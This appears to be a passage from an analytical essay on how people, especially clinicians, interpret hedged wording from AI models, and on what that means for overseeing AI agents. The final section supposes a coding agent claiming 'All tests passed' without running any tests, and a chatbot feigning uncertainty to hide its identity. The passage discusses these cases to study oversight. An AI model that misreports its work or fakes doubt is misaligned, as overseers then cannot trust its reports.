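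The scoring also ignored how strongly each term affected certainty. A term counted as +1 if it made a statement less certain, −1 if it made it more certain and 0 if it was neutral. "Likely" counted as +1, and "possibly" presumably did too, so the score would not have changed if a clinician replaced "possibly" with "likely", even though that edit is the clearest sign that the clinician found the hedge too strong.

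Even a well-measured change from "likely" to "possibly" could have several causes. The clinician might read "likely" as stronger than the model's confidence, might have information about the patient that the model lacked, or might want legal protection. In earlier interviews that the researchers cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Asking clinicians before they edited the draft what probability it conveyed would show whether they had misread it.

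Other research on clinicians mostly adds to the concern. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany described models that sounded very certain and revealed their limitations only when challenged. Some recognized that agreement from a model could give them a false sense of security. The interviews don't show whether noticing these problems protects trainees from them.

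According to *Possible or Definite?* (2026), models can also change how certain a diagnosis sounds when they process clinical text, even when explicitly told to preserve the uncertainty. If a summary changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a doctor reading it won't see that the diagnosis was uncertain.

### From paid participants to professionals

Most of the direct evidence on how people read models' hedges comes from paid online participants. Their interpretations probably carry over fairly well to professionals. Members of the public in Wintle and colleagues' study and analysts in Ho and colleagues' study gave "likely" nearly the same average value, although individuals within each group disagreed. But people rather than models wrote the sentences and phrases in these studies, and professionals might read a model's "likely" differently.

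Results on spotting errors carry over less well. Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered 71% of the questions correctly on their own, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants scored only about 51% on multiple-choice questions even after seeing GPT-3.5's answer. People who know the subject can judge the content of an answer and depend less on its tone. But overseers often approve work outside their specialty, and a manager who signs off on a model's legal or technical analysis may resemble the online participants more than the physicians.

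The rates at which people rely on hedged answers are the hardest findings to apply to other settings, because they depend on how serious a mistake would be and how long it takes to check. Professionals have a reason to check answers because they are responsible for the result, but a heavy workload discourages checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies, ten of which described overreliance or related biases among clinicians. It also reports cases in which clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI. The review shows that expertise doesn't reliably prevent overreliance, but ten in 57 isn't an estimate of how often clinicians rely too much on AI, since the studies had different aims.

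These studies are about clinicians, and their results may not apply to lawyers, intelligence analysts or software reviewers. A software reviewer can often settle a doubt by running a test, while an intelligence analyst may have to wait months to learn whether a forecast was right.

Progress reports from AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, differ even more from the trivia answers in many experiments. "The migration should be complete" could mean that the agent gives success a high probability, or that it hasn't checked. A report may also contain many hedged claims. If each of ten steps is "very likely" to have worked, meaning a 90% chance, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten worked is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An overseer could understand every "very likely" correctly and still badly overestimate the chance that the whole task succeeded. Dhami and Mandel's evidence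 that people combine probabilities less accurately when they read them in words suggests that this mistake would be common. Testing this would require real progress reports and the people who review them.

### Misunderstanding and false reporting

Suppose a coding agent writes "All tests passed" when it never ran the tests. A better scale for words like "probably" would not help, because the overseer already understands the sentence correctly and the problem is that it is false.

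Hedges can also be false. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer instructs a chatbot based on GPT-4 to hide which model it uses by saying that it doesn't know or by deflecting the question. When a user asks about the model, OpenAI counts a reply that begins "I'm not sure" as compliant. A user who takes this as doubt has understood the phrase correctly, but the doubt isn't real. By default, OpenAI tells models not to mislead people and to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and actions, but explicit instructions can override this.

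Citations can be misleading too. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged that only 61% of the individual sources supported the AI's answer. Readers who assume that a cited source supports the answer understand what a citation means, but they would often be wrong about these sources.

An overseer needs different evidence to identify each problem.

| Problem | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
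|---|---|---|
| The reader misunderstands the word | The model uses "likely" for 0.70 and the reader takes it to mean 0.85 | The reader's own estimate of the model's confidence |
| The wording doesn't match the model's internal confidence | The model says "likely" at 0.40 | Repeated answers or token probabilities |
| The model reports something false | "All tests passed", when no tests ran | A log of the agent's actions, or a new test run |

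The second and third problems can overlap, but an overseer can detect either one without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

The size of a loss isn't enough to tell whether an overseer misunderstood the model's wording or the model made a false claim. In the checking example, an overseer who skips 1,000 answers because the model falsely claims to have verified them loses the same 15,000, if 300 are wrong, as one who misunderstands "likely". A key showing that "likely" means 70% would lead the overseer who misunderstood the word to check the answers, but a key defining "verified" as 99% certain would only make the other overseer more willing to trust a false claim.
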